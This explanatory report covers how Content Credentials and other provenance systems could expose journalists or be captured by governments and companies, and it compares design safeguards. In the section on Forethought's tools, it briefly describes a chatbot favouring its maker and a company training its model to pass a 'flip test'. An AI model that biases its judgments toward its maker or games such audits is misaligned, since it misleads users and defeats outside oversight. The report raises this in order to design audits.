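In July 2026 the human rights organization WITNESS published a study of how a hostile government or company could misuse Content Credentials. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* describes the study as seven fictional scenarios supported by a technical research paper. Such scenarios can help designers see how a harm could happen while they can still change the system, but they can't show how often it will happen.

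Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the study at length. In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. When she installed the program, she filled in the fields for her name, email address and country. By default, the program attaches these details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it, and it is written for readers who know the C2PA specifications.

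For most of the year this does no harm, since she wants credit for her work. Then she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers organizing without official recognition. She wants to send the clip anonymously to a foreign press freedom group, but she doesn't think to check the credentials before exporting the file, so the group receives her name as well.

No law forces her to identify herself, and she hasn't used AI, but her distributors' contracts and one careless default setting are enough to put her name in the record. An experienced recipient might notice her name and remove the record before publishing the clip, but that would also remove the proof of where the clip came from. A better default would have protected her and preserved that proof.

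A second scenario is harder to prevent. A human rights organization documents war crimes and keeps its staff's names out of the files. It uses the same software in safer countries, where it signs its work with its own name. A hostile government notices that the anonymous footage carries the same software signature as the signed work, and it knows the organization has people in the area. Because so few others there use the program, the government can work out who filmed the crimes.

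Details that look harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Suppose 100,000 people filmed events in a capital city on one day. If one in 50 used a particular phone model and, independently, one in 200 used a particular editing program, only about ten people would match both. A time and a rough location could narrow the ten to one.

In other scenarios, a government traces a reporter after passing a law against disinformation, a local newsroom's secret work with a foreign partner comes to light, and an anonymous video maker is identified. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* mentions another, in which someone is refused a role in verifying online content because the government considers them ideologically unsuitable. That scenario concerns control over the verifiers rather than exposure of the people they check.

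Readers may leave traces too. If their software has to contact a server to check a picture, the server can record their internet address, the time and the picture. A government that obtained the logs could see who had checked pictures of a particular protest. The EU code requires detection services to delete uploaded content immediately after checking it, but they may keep limited traffic logs for security. It also lets companies supply detection software that runs on people's own computers and need not leave a log anywhere else.

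### What optional identity fields and redaction can prevent

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that the standard's developers had moved personal identity out of the core specification and into an extension by a separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group. The research, done from October 2023 to June 2025, drew on technical documents, developers' public discussions and interviews with people who had worked with C2PA. The extension lets a person or organization prove control of a digital identity and link that identity to a file. The review also describes ways to connect commercial and government identity systems to this process.

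The extension is optional, so software can create a valid record without naming anyone. C2PA also lets signers use pseudonyms. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways for a photographer to sign as an unnamed member of a news agency.

C2PA also allows redaction, or removing a sensitive statement from the record before publication. An editor could delete the coordinates of a secret meeting and keep the rest of the picture's history. But the World Privacy Forum points out that some kinds of statement cannot be redacted, and that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases. Redaction also doesn't help the filmmaker, because she doesn't know that her name is in the record.

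These features can therefore prevent many accidental disclosures if software makers choose careful defaults and editors know what to look for. They offer much less protection against someone who compares many files, and none against a government that makes an optional field compulsory.

C2PA's designers know about these dangers. One of C2PA's principles is that its specifications "must not lend themselves to abuse, harm and threats to human rights". But C2PA accepts in its harms documentation, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, that state actors might misuse the system. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists searches for everything recorded in an area as a significant concern, because journalists are expected to want such searches too. A search that an investigator could use to find footage of a police shooting could also help the police find everyone who filmed it.

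### What a government could require without changing the standard

Suppose a government sets up its own certificate authority and gives certificates only to journalists who register with the information ministry and give it their home address. It then orders platforms to show a "verified" badge on registered journalists' pictures and a warning on everyone else's. The ministry could revoke the certificates of journalists who embarrassed it.

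WITNESS says that making journalists register in this way "would require no modification to the specifications whatsoever". Software also could not distinguish the government's demand from a legitimate one, such as a news agency's rule that its own staff sign their work. C2PA could refuse to put the ministry's certificate authority on its trust list, much as browser makers rejected Kazakhstan's certificate. But the government could then require platforms in the country to use a national trust list. Russia's experience with website certificates suggests that people would have to use that list for some purposes, even if they didn't trust it.

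If the government also banned unregistered pictures, the system would score 8 out of 8 on the centralization scale, the same as English printing after 1662. The English law likewise required printers to put their names on their work, which made them easier to punish.

An earlier WITNESS presentation, *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, had already identified a possible abuse in which laws use C2PA to force journalists to identify themselves. In the 2026 study, WITNESS considers a well-meaning regulator the more likely near-term threat. Such a regulator might require C2PA records without understanding what information they can carry, which could have the same result as deliberate misuse.

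The EU's code shows that regulators can respond to this warning. In *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026), WITNESS complained that the first draft did not mention privacy. It asked for a clear statement that marks should not contain personal information by default. The final code encourages companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of any extra details they add to the metadata. If such information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, companies must follow EU data protection law and are encouraged to store it separately from the AI mark. This is a large improvement on the draft, but weaker than what WITNESS wanted, because much of it is advice.

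### Control without names

A government could also use marking rules against its critics without learning who they are. The clearest opportunity is China's "suspected" label. If officials pressed a platform to put it on a genuine video of a protest, the government could more easily dismiss the video as fake, and viewers would have no easy way to prove the label wrong. Platforms might also mislabel genuine videos by mistake, since detection tools often fail. A false label does less damage where people can appeal to an independent court or find the same video elsewhere.

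India's three-hour deadline for removing content, introduced alongside its marking rules, gives a platform little time to question an order, and a platform that refuses risks losing its legal protection. The deadline covers unlawful content in general, so the government can use it without a provenance record, which makes the removal power more important here than the marking rules.

The EU's rules leave some room for selective enforcement. Publishers don't have to label AI-written text if a person takes genuine editorial responsibility for it, but Faegre Drinker notes that a routine review is not enough. A national authority could accept a friendly newspaper's editing as genuine and investigate a critical one for the same practice. The critical newspaper could go to court, but it would spend time and money even if it won. A small publisher that lost could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide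 turnover.

Many laws that depend on an official's judgement could become a means of political control. The EU rule gives officials less power than Singapore's ministers have over false statements, because a publisher can keep its text online with a label and the authority does not decide whether the text is accurate.

### Documented harms and projected ones

There seems to be no publicly known case of a government using Content Credentials to find a journalist or activist, and the WITNESS scenarios are fictional. But researchers have found weaknesses in working systems that could expose people, though this isn't evidence that anyone has been harmed. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025) reports substantial privacy problems when news organizations use the standard, and warns that photographers in the field may be in physical danger if their identity, location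 or equipment becomes known.

Older kinds of metadata have revealed people's locations. WITNESS mentions John McAfee, a software entrepreneur who was avoiding Belize's police in 2012. A magazine published a photograph of him online, and the coordinates stored in the file showed that it was taken in Guatemala.

Color printers are a closer precedent for marks that governments can exploit. Many mark every page with tiny yellow dots that record the printer's serial number and often the date and time. The dots were meant to combat counterfeit money, but they can also help trace a leaked document. In 2017 a news site published a secret American intelligence report with the dots still visible. The government arrested Reality Winner, the contractor who had leaked it. But investigators said they had found her by checking who had printed the report and which of those people had emailed the news site,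 so the dots may not have helped.

Winner's case suggests why provenance records might add little to a government's existing powers. Police can already use phone records, account details, informants and seized devices. China required online services to verify their users' identities years before it required them to label AI content. A government that wants to identify people doesn't have to start with provenance, which weakens the argument that marking laws are the first step toward compulsory identification.

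Provenance records could still expose people whom ordinary identity rules miss. A government can order a domestic platform to name a user, but it cannot easily order a foreign newspaper to name its source. If the published file contains the source's name, or a recognizable combination of device, time and software, the government may be able to identify the source just by downloading it. Provenance records therefore pose a greater risk to exiled newspapers and their sources at home than to people who post on platforms that already have their identities on record.

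The lack of known cases also offers little reassurance. The EU's and California's rules are four months old, most people's cameras do not yet sign pictures, and a secret police force would not disclose how it had found someone.

WITNESS nevertheless wants the marking rules to succeed. When some people consulted on the EU code argued that several layers of marks were infeasible, WITNESS disagreed and pointed to Adobe, Google and OpenAI products that already used them. Jacobo Castellanos, who presented its 2026 study, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust". The organization has spent decades helping people use video as evidence of abuses. Provenance can make it harder for a government to dismiss their recordings as fake, but it can also help the government find the people who made them.

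## Which designs make a verifier hard to capture?

A provenance system that protects photographers today could later come under the control of someone who wants to silence them. No design rules this out, but some make capture harder, and others make it easier to notice and reverse.

Suppose an independent newspaper signs its photographs with a certificate that readers' software accepts. Someone who wanted to damage the newspaper could attack this arrangement in four ways:

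- A government orders the verifier to withdraw the certificate or to name the photographers.
- A dominant company, such as the largest social network, threatens to ignore the verifier unless it drops the newspaper.
- A thief copies a private key and uses it to sign fakes.
- Someone inside the verifier quietly removes the newspaper, without an announcement or a reason.

A defense against one attack may be useless against another. A vault, for example, protects a key from thieves but not from a minister who can order the owner to open it.

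### Dividing control among trustees

A verifier is harder to capture when nobody can decide alone. Suppose nine trustees control a trust list, and five of them must agree to any change. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting the list's signing key into nine shares and requiring any five to produce a valid signature, so a thief would have to steal five shares.

If each trustee has a 20% chance of capture, independently of the others, the probabilities of capturing exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine trustees add up to about 2%:

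P(at least 5 of 9) = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(9−*k*), for *k* = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.0165 + 0.0028 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.02

Nine fairly vulnerable people are therefore about ten times harder to capture as a group than any one of them is alone.

This result depends on the trustees being independent of one another. If all nine trustees answer to one government, which has a 20% chance of turning hostile and can force them all to obey, the chance of capture is 20% again. If three such governments each control three trustees, capture requires two of the governments to turn hostile, and the chance is about 10%. It falls to 2% only if the trustees answer to nine different governments. A shared employer or funder can link trustees in the same way.

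The master key for the internet's naming system has some protection against capture. Volunteers from several countries help control it, and using it normally requires at least three of the seven assigned to a site. But both sites are in the United States and are run by a Californian nonprofit, so having volunteers from other countries only partly protects the key against an order from American authorities.

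Requiring a larger majority makes it easier to block decisions. If seven of the nine trustees had to agree, the chance of capturing enough of them to make a change would be only about 0.03%. But three captured trustees could block every decision, including one to remove a thief's key, and the chance of capturing at least three is 26%.

The trustees also need to act quickly, because an attacker with a stolen key can do damage within hours. They could let any two of them suspend a certificate for 48 hours while the others meet. However, the chance that at least two of the nine are captured is 56%, and a suspension just before an election might be all an attacker wants.

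### A ledger run by press freedom groups

*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes shared control over the records of individual photographs. Ryan argues that companies' commercial interests may conflict with the public's, so press freedom groups and fact-checking networks should run the system instead. News producers such as Reuters would not help run it, because they would then be judging their own pictures.

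A photograph would go through these steps:

1. The camera computes a hash of the pixels and encrypts a token that identifies its sensor. It sends both to two servers run by different organizations.
2. Each server passes the token to the camera's manufacturer, which confirms that it comes from a genuine camera.
3. If both servers get the manufacturer's approval, they send the hash to the organizations that keep the ledger, called validators.
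4. The validators add the hash to the ledger once 67% of them agree.

Anyone can then compute a picture's hash and look it up. The record survives even if a social network strips the metadata from the file.

Ryan recommends ten validators, which would let the ledger withstand the capture of three, but four captured validators could censor photographs or approve false records. If each had an independent 20% chance of capture, the chance that at least four would be captured would be about 12%, six times the figure for the nine trustees. If a government compelled one validator to cooperate, the others could vote it out, but only if they found out about the order. They could also vote out an honest member.

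A manufacturer has to approve every record, so the consortium would not control the whole process. A government could bypass the validators and order the manufacturer to reject certain cameras. The design also seems to protect privacy less than Ryan suggests. The manufacturer never receives the picture's hash, but it signs a hash of the whole record. Since the records are public, a manufacturer that kept those hashes could probably match them to the ledger and learn which sensor took which picture.

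The ledger stores an exact hash, so a compressed copy on a social network would not match the original's record. This contradicts Ryan's claim that verification would survive compression.

The estimated costs are modest, at $100 to $150 a month for each validator, a joining fee of $5,000 to $10,000, and about $2 per camera. So far the system exists only as a prototype built on a hobbyist's computer, and Ryan acknowledges that the coalition still has to be formed.

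### Choosing among trust lists

Readers could also protect themselves by using several trust lists. C2PA's official list covers certificate authorities. Other organizations can publish their own lists, and some name publishers directly, such as IPTC's list of verified news publishers, which Paquin mentions. If one list dropped the newspaper, software that also used other lists could still recognize its pictures.

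How well this works depends on how the software combines the lists. Suppose there are three lists, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. If the software accepts a signer that appears on any one of them, an attacker has to capture all three to remove the newspaper, and the chance of that is 0.1%. But a forger can get in through a single captured list, and the chance that at least one is captured is 27%. If the software requires two lists out of three, each attack has about a 3% chance of success, but small newspapers would have to qualify for two lists instead of one.

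A choice of lists is weak protection if readers have to make the choice themselves. A phone maker or social network that picked the default list would have much of the power of a single verifier. The lists would protect ordinary readers only if the software used several of them by default.

Paquin's draft *Web Domain Trust Anchor proposal* would let people vouch for themselves. A photographer would publish a public key on their own website, and verification software would check that it matched the key used to sign a picture. Readers would see the website's name and decide whether to trust it. The photographer would revoke a key by deleting it from the site.

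There would be no list that the photographer could be removed from, but a government could still seize the domain name or order the hosting company to delete the key. According to the proposal, someone who took over the site could stop people from verifying pictures but could not sign new ones as the real owner. That seems too optimistic, because whoever took over the site could publish another key and sign fakes under the same website name. Checking a picture would also require contacting the website, which could reveal who was checking.

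### Making removals public

Transparency logs have helped people detect false website certificates, and they could also help people notice when a media verifier quietly removes a newspaper from its trust list. The verifier would have to publish every change to the list and every revocation in the log, with a date and a reason. Readers' software would ignore any revocation missing from the log. The newspaper, its readers and rival verifiers would all see the change and could ask for evidence.

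Even with a log, a verifier could openly obey a government, and the reason it publishes might be false. To guard against a false reason, it would need to publish enough evidence for an outside expert to test that reason, as Horshack's demonstration with the Nikon camera allowed. This would be difficult for Apple because its private fraud model can contribute to a decision to revoke pictures.

Logging every certificate would also be harder for photographs than for websites. Paquin reports that Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so a complete log would need an entry for every signed photograph. Logging only certificate authorities, publishers and revocations would be easier, but it would miss a false certificate issued to an individual camera. No certificate log would reveal that a thief had copied a key, because the thief would not need a new certificate.

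### Signing as an unnamed member of a newsroom

A verifier cannot obey an order to name a photographer if it does not know who took the picture. Apple conceals its users' identities by using a single signature for all of them, but this makes one company vouch for everyone. Paquin describes ways a news agency could provide similar protection.

Issuers can always recognize the certificates that C2PA now requires. Single-use certificates, like those on the Pixel 10, stop readers from linking two pictures to the same phone, but the issuer can still trace each one. A photographer could make their own certificate under a pseudonym, but it would not prove that they worked for a news agency.

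Two newer methods could hide the photographer from the agency as well. In one, the agency signs a digital credential for each photographer, whose software then creates a fresh proof for every picture. The proof reveals only that the photographer belongs to the agency, and nobody can tell whether two proofs came from the same person. C2PA's standard does not yet support these proofs.

In the other method, the photographer signs the picture in the ordinary way before publication. Software then replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This proof shows that someone signed the picture with a valid certificate from the agency's authority and that nobody has changed it since. The agency could keep its existing certificates, but verification tools would need an update to read the proof. Paquin has built prototypes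 of both methods.

The size of the group limits the protection. If an agency has 300 photographers but only two in the country where the picture was taken, the police have two suspects. Other details in the file could narrow the list further, as in the WITNESS scenarios.

Anonymity also makes key theft harder to handle. If a fake appeared with a valid proof of membership, the agency could not tell which photographer's key the thief had used, so it might have to replace all 300 credentials. The proof also would not help if a government ordered platforms to reject the whole agency.

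### Letting a crowd decide

None of the designs described so far can determine whether a claim is accurate. X's Community Notes divides that judgment among so many volunteers that no government could easily threaten them all. A majority vote would let the larger political side win every dispute, so the system selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula, using the system's original name. The algorithm predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

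predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The term *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If they have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X shows the note if this score is at least 0.40.

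Suppose *μ* is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and viewpoints are −1 for left-wing raters and +1 for right-wing ones. Three notes get these ratings:

| Note | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Note's viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | Helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All say helpful | All say unhelpful | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| B | All say helpful | All say helpful | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |
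| C | All say helpful | None have rated it | −0.58 | 0.12 | No |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches the ratings. Every rating of note C is favorable, so it would pass an ordinary vote. But those ratings could mean either that the note is good or that left-wing people like it. The algorithm penalizes large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores, so it attributes most of the approval to politics. The real calculation estimates all the terms at once and filters out unreliable raters, but otherwise works the same way.

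### Effects, speed and coverage

People who see the notes seem to learn from them. In a 2022 survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, notes chosen by the algorithm made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post. The effect did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans, though Republicans were less likely to call the notes helpful.

Notes also slow the spread of posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%. But if a post already has 70% of the reposts it would otherwise get when the note appears, a 46% cut in the rest reduces the total by only 14%. Being corrected also doesn't seem to change people's posting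 habits. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared posts that displayed a note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, and found no clear difference in what the users posted later.

Requiring agreement between opposing raters makes Community Notes harder to capture but also slow, and may leave the most divisive claims without a note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X had published only 8.3% of the notes submitted by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict.

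X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, and Miller and colleagues say this has helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters judged 13% of AI-written notes helpful, compared with 18% of human ones, but rejected fewer of the AI notes as unhelpful.

By June 2026, one AI writer made by X's owner was producing 52% of the notes that X showed. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and the company has published the AI's code. But because its AI drafts most of the notes that appear, the company strongly influences which posts get corrected and what the corrections say.

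### Can a minority capture the crowd?

Power can be unevenly spread even when a verifier has many volunteers. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most partisan. When they reran the algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) would no longer have been published.

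Ten people out of about 1.3 million therefore had a surprising amount of influence, though this does not show that they used it badly. The simulation also recalculated old notes, whereas X normally locks a note's status after two weeks. But the researchers could run this test only because X publishes its code and ratings. If X hid notes about a favored politician, outsiders could compare the notes it showed with the ones the algorithm should have chosen.

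Deliberate attacks could do more damage. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system published only unhelpful notes when about 12% of raters consistently voted against notes they knew to be helpful. Real saboteurs would have to recruit many people or run many accounts, and X could change its rules once it noticed the attack.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a Community Note on one of its false claims. The note had already appeared on X, but it lost its status after about a day. The channel's appeal may not have been the only cause, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. In this case, a disfavored source was removed without any order from a government or a company.

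### Meta drops its fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would end its American partnership with professional fact-checkers, who he said had been too politically biased, and introduce its own version of Community Notes. The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, returned to office. When a reporter asked Trump whether the change was a response to his threats, he said "probably". Whatever the motive, the fact-checkers' independence from one another did not protect them, because they all depended on one company to display their work.

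Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts each day as it did under the old program. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found corrective notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American fact-checkers had examined since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta's claim and this finding can both be true if volunteers mostly correct other kinds of post. AFP's selection is not a neutral measure of which posts matter, but the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

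After a year and a half, Meta's Community Notes had 1.4 million volunteer contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, urged the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

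Keeping both professional fact-checks and volunteer notes would help in practice, because volunteers often cite the fact-checks. It would also make capture harder, since an attacker would have to deal with two quite different kinds of verifier. However, Meta's notes are harder to audit than X's. Truong and colleagues could not study them because Meta did not provide access to its data or algorithm.

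### AI tools that readers could audit

The research organization Forethought has suggested going much further. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools:

- notes like those on X, but for the whole web
- software that highlights misleading rhetoric
- records of how reliable public figures have been
- tests of whether AI systems are honest and unbiased
- a way to trace any claim back to its original evidence

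These are untested proposals. Forethought estimates that a good AI-written note on a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Checking the rhetoric in everything one person reads would cost at least a dollar an hour, and possibly far more.

Tests of AI systems are the most useful defense against capture by a company. A "flip test" gives a model the same scenario twice and changes only the organization involved. If a chatbot criticizes a misleading statement from a rival company 60% of the time, but the same statement from its own maker only 40% of the time, it is favoring its maker. Outsiders can run such a test without seeing the company's code, although a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

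Web-wide notes could concentrate power in whoever runs the software that selects them. Forethought suggests that AI could predict which notes readers across the political spectrum would find helpful, so that those notes could be published before many people had rated them. Readers' actual reactions would provide a later check, but the software's operator would decide which notes appeared in the first hours, when most people see a post.

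Forethought sees trust and adoption as bigger obstacles than technology. Unreliable public figures would have a strong incentive to attack their ratings and promote rival tools. Forethought proposes making the methods auditable and letting users adjust them or choose their own trusted sources. Auditable methods would help expose a captured tool, but user control could also let each faction build a verifier that always agreed with it.

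### Britain's royal charter

Britain tried to solve a similar problem by law. In 2011 the public learned that the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. Brian Leveson, the judge who led the resulting inquiry, concluded in 2012 that newspapers needed a regulator independent of both publishers and politicians.

A royal charter followed in 2013. It addressed Shapiro's question of who guards the guardians by creating a Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether a press regulator meets standards such as independence and low-cost arbitration. The panel does not judge articles or hear complaints. Ministers, members of the House of Commons and working editors cannot sit on its board, and changing the charter takes a two-thirds majority in each house of Parliament.

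Most large publishers refused to take part. In 2014 they set up their own regulator, IPSO, which has never applied for recognition. The Guardian and the Financial Times handle complaints themselves. The only recognized regulator, Impress, mainly covers small publishers.

The publishers objected that politicians had negotiated the charter, and many said it would end the freedom the press had enjoyed since licensing lapsed in 1695. A future Parliament could also remove the two-thirds rule by an ordinary vote. The publishers particularly disliked a law meant to encourage them to join. It could have made a newspaper outside a recognized regulator pay both sides' legal costs in a libel or privacy case, even if the newspaper won. Some also distrusted Impress because much of its money came from the family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the News of the World.

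Campaigners for victims of press abuse said the publishers simply preferred a regulator they paid for. Both sides had a point. IPSO depends on the publishers' money much as an accountant depends on one large client, but the rule on costs would have given the government a powerful way to put pressure on newspapers. Ministers never brought that rule into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

The charter protected the panel well from the usual forms of political interference, but this did little good because the large newspapers stayed out. A voluntary verifier can fail because the people it should check don't join, but forcing them to join makes the verifier more dangerous if someone captures it.

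### Three legal safeguards

Other laws could limit the damage a captured verifier does. One would forbid platforms from hiding content, or labeling it suspicious, only because it lacks a signed provenance record. Platforms could still remove fakes. Our imaginary newspaper could then lose its certificate and still reach its readers.

Such a ban would be hard to enforce against platforms, whose ranking software uses many signals. In the United States it might also conflict with the Constitution, since the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that platforms' choices about what to display are protected speech. The ban would be easier to apply to government agencies, such as an election authority that accepted only signed pictures as evidence. Neither version could stop readers from doubting unsigned pictures.

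A right of appeal to an independent court works best against government orders, though Singapore's law shows that the details matter. An appeal protects a newspaper much better if the government has to prove its case and the order has no effect until a judge has ruled. But a dangerous fake would then stay up until the ruling. A reasonable compromise would let an order take effect at once but cancel it automatically unless a judge confirmed it within, say, 48 hours. The EU's Digital Services Act provides a milder safeguard against companies. It makes platforms give users reasons for removing their posts and lets users take the dispute to an outside body, though that body's decision is not binding.

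If a power has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must get it renewed. England's press licensing lapsed this way, which was much easier than passing a repeal. But renewal can become routine. The US Congress gave a foreign surveillance power an expiry date in 2008, then extended the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date is most useful if an independent body has to report beforehand on how officials have used the power.

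### What each design protects against

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each design resists the four attacks. "Strong" means that the attack would usually fail or that others could quickly undo it.

| Design | Government order | Dominant company | Stolen key | Quiet removal | Costs in speed, money and usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine trustees, all in different countries | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Slow in an emergency; moderate running costs |
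| Software that requires two trust lists out of three | Partial | Weak if the company sets the defaults | Partial | Strong | Extra applications for publishers; confusing if lists disagree |
| Public log of list changes and revocations | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Cheap and fast, but somebody has to watch it |
| Anonymous newsroom signing | Strong against naming, weak against removal | Weak | Weak | Weak | New software; harder to trace misuse |
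| Birthmark | Partial | Weak, because manufacturers must approve records | Partial | Partial | About $2 per camera; altered copies don't match |
| Community Notes on X | Partial | Weak | No key to steal, but vulnerable to fake accounts | Partial | Cheap, but slow and often absent |
| Panel that recognizes regulators | Partial | Partial | Not relevant | Partial | Years to set up; may attract few members |
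| Ban on penalizing unsigned content | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Cheap for publishers, hard to enforce |
| Appeal to an independent court | Strong where courts are independent | Partial | Weak | Partial | Days to years; expensive for small publishers |
| Expiry dates | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | Cheap, but slow to take effect |

The designs in the table protect least against dominant companies. Most of them constrain how a verifier reaches its decision, but a company that controls what users see can ignore or hide that decision. Competition between platforms and a legal duty to display valid records would help more than additional cryptography, though such a duty would give the government some influence over what counts as valid.

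A sensible combination for the imaginary newspaper would be trustees in several countries, software that uses more than one list, and a right of appeal. The public log should come first, because it costs little and the other protections depend on it. The newspaper cannot appeal against a removal, or ask another list's operator for help, until it knows about the removal.
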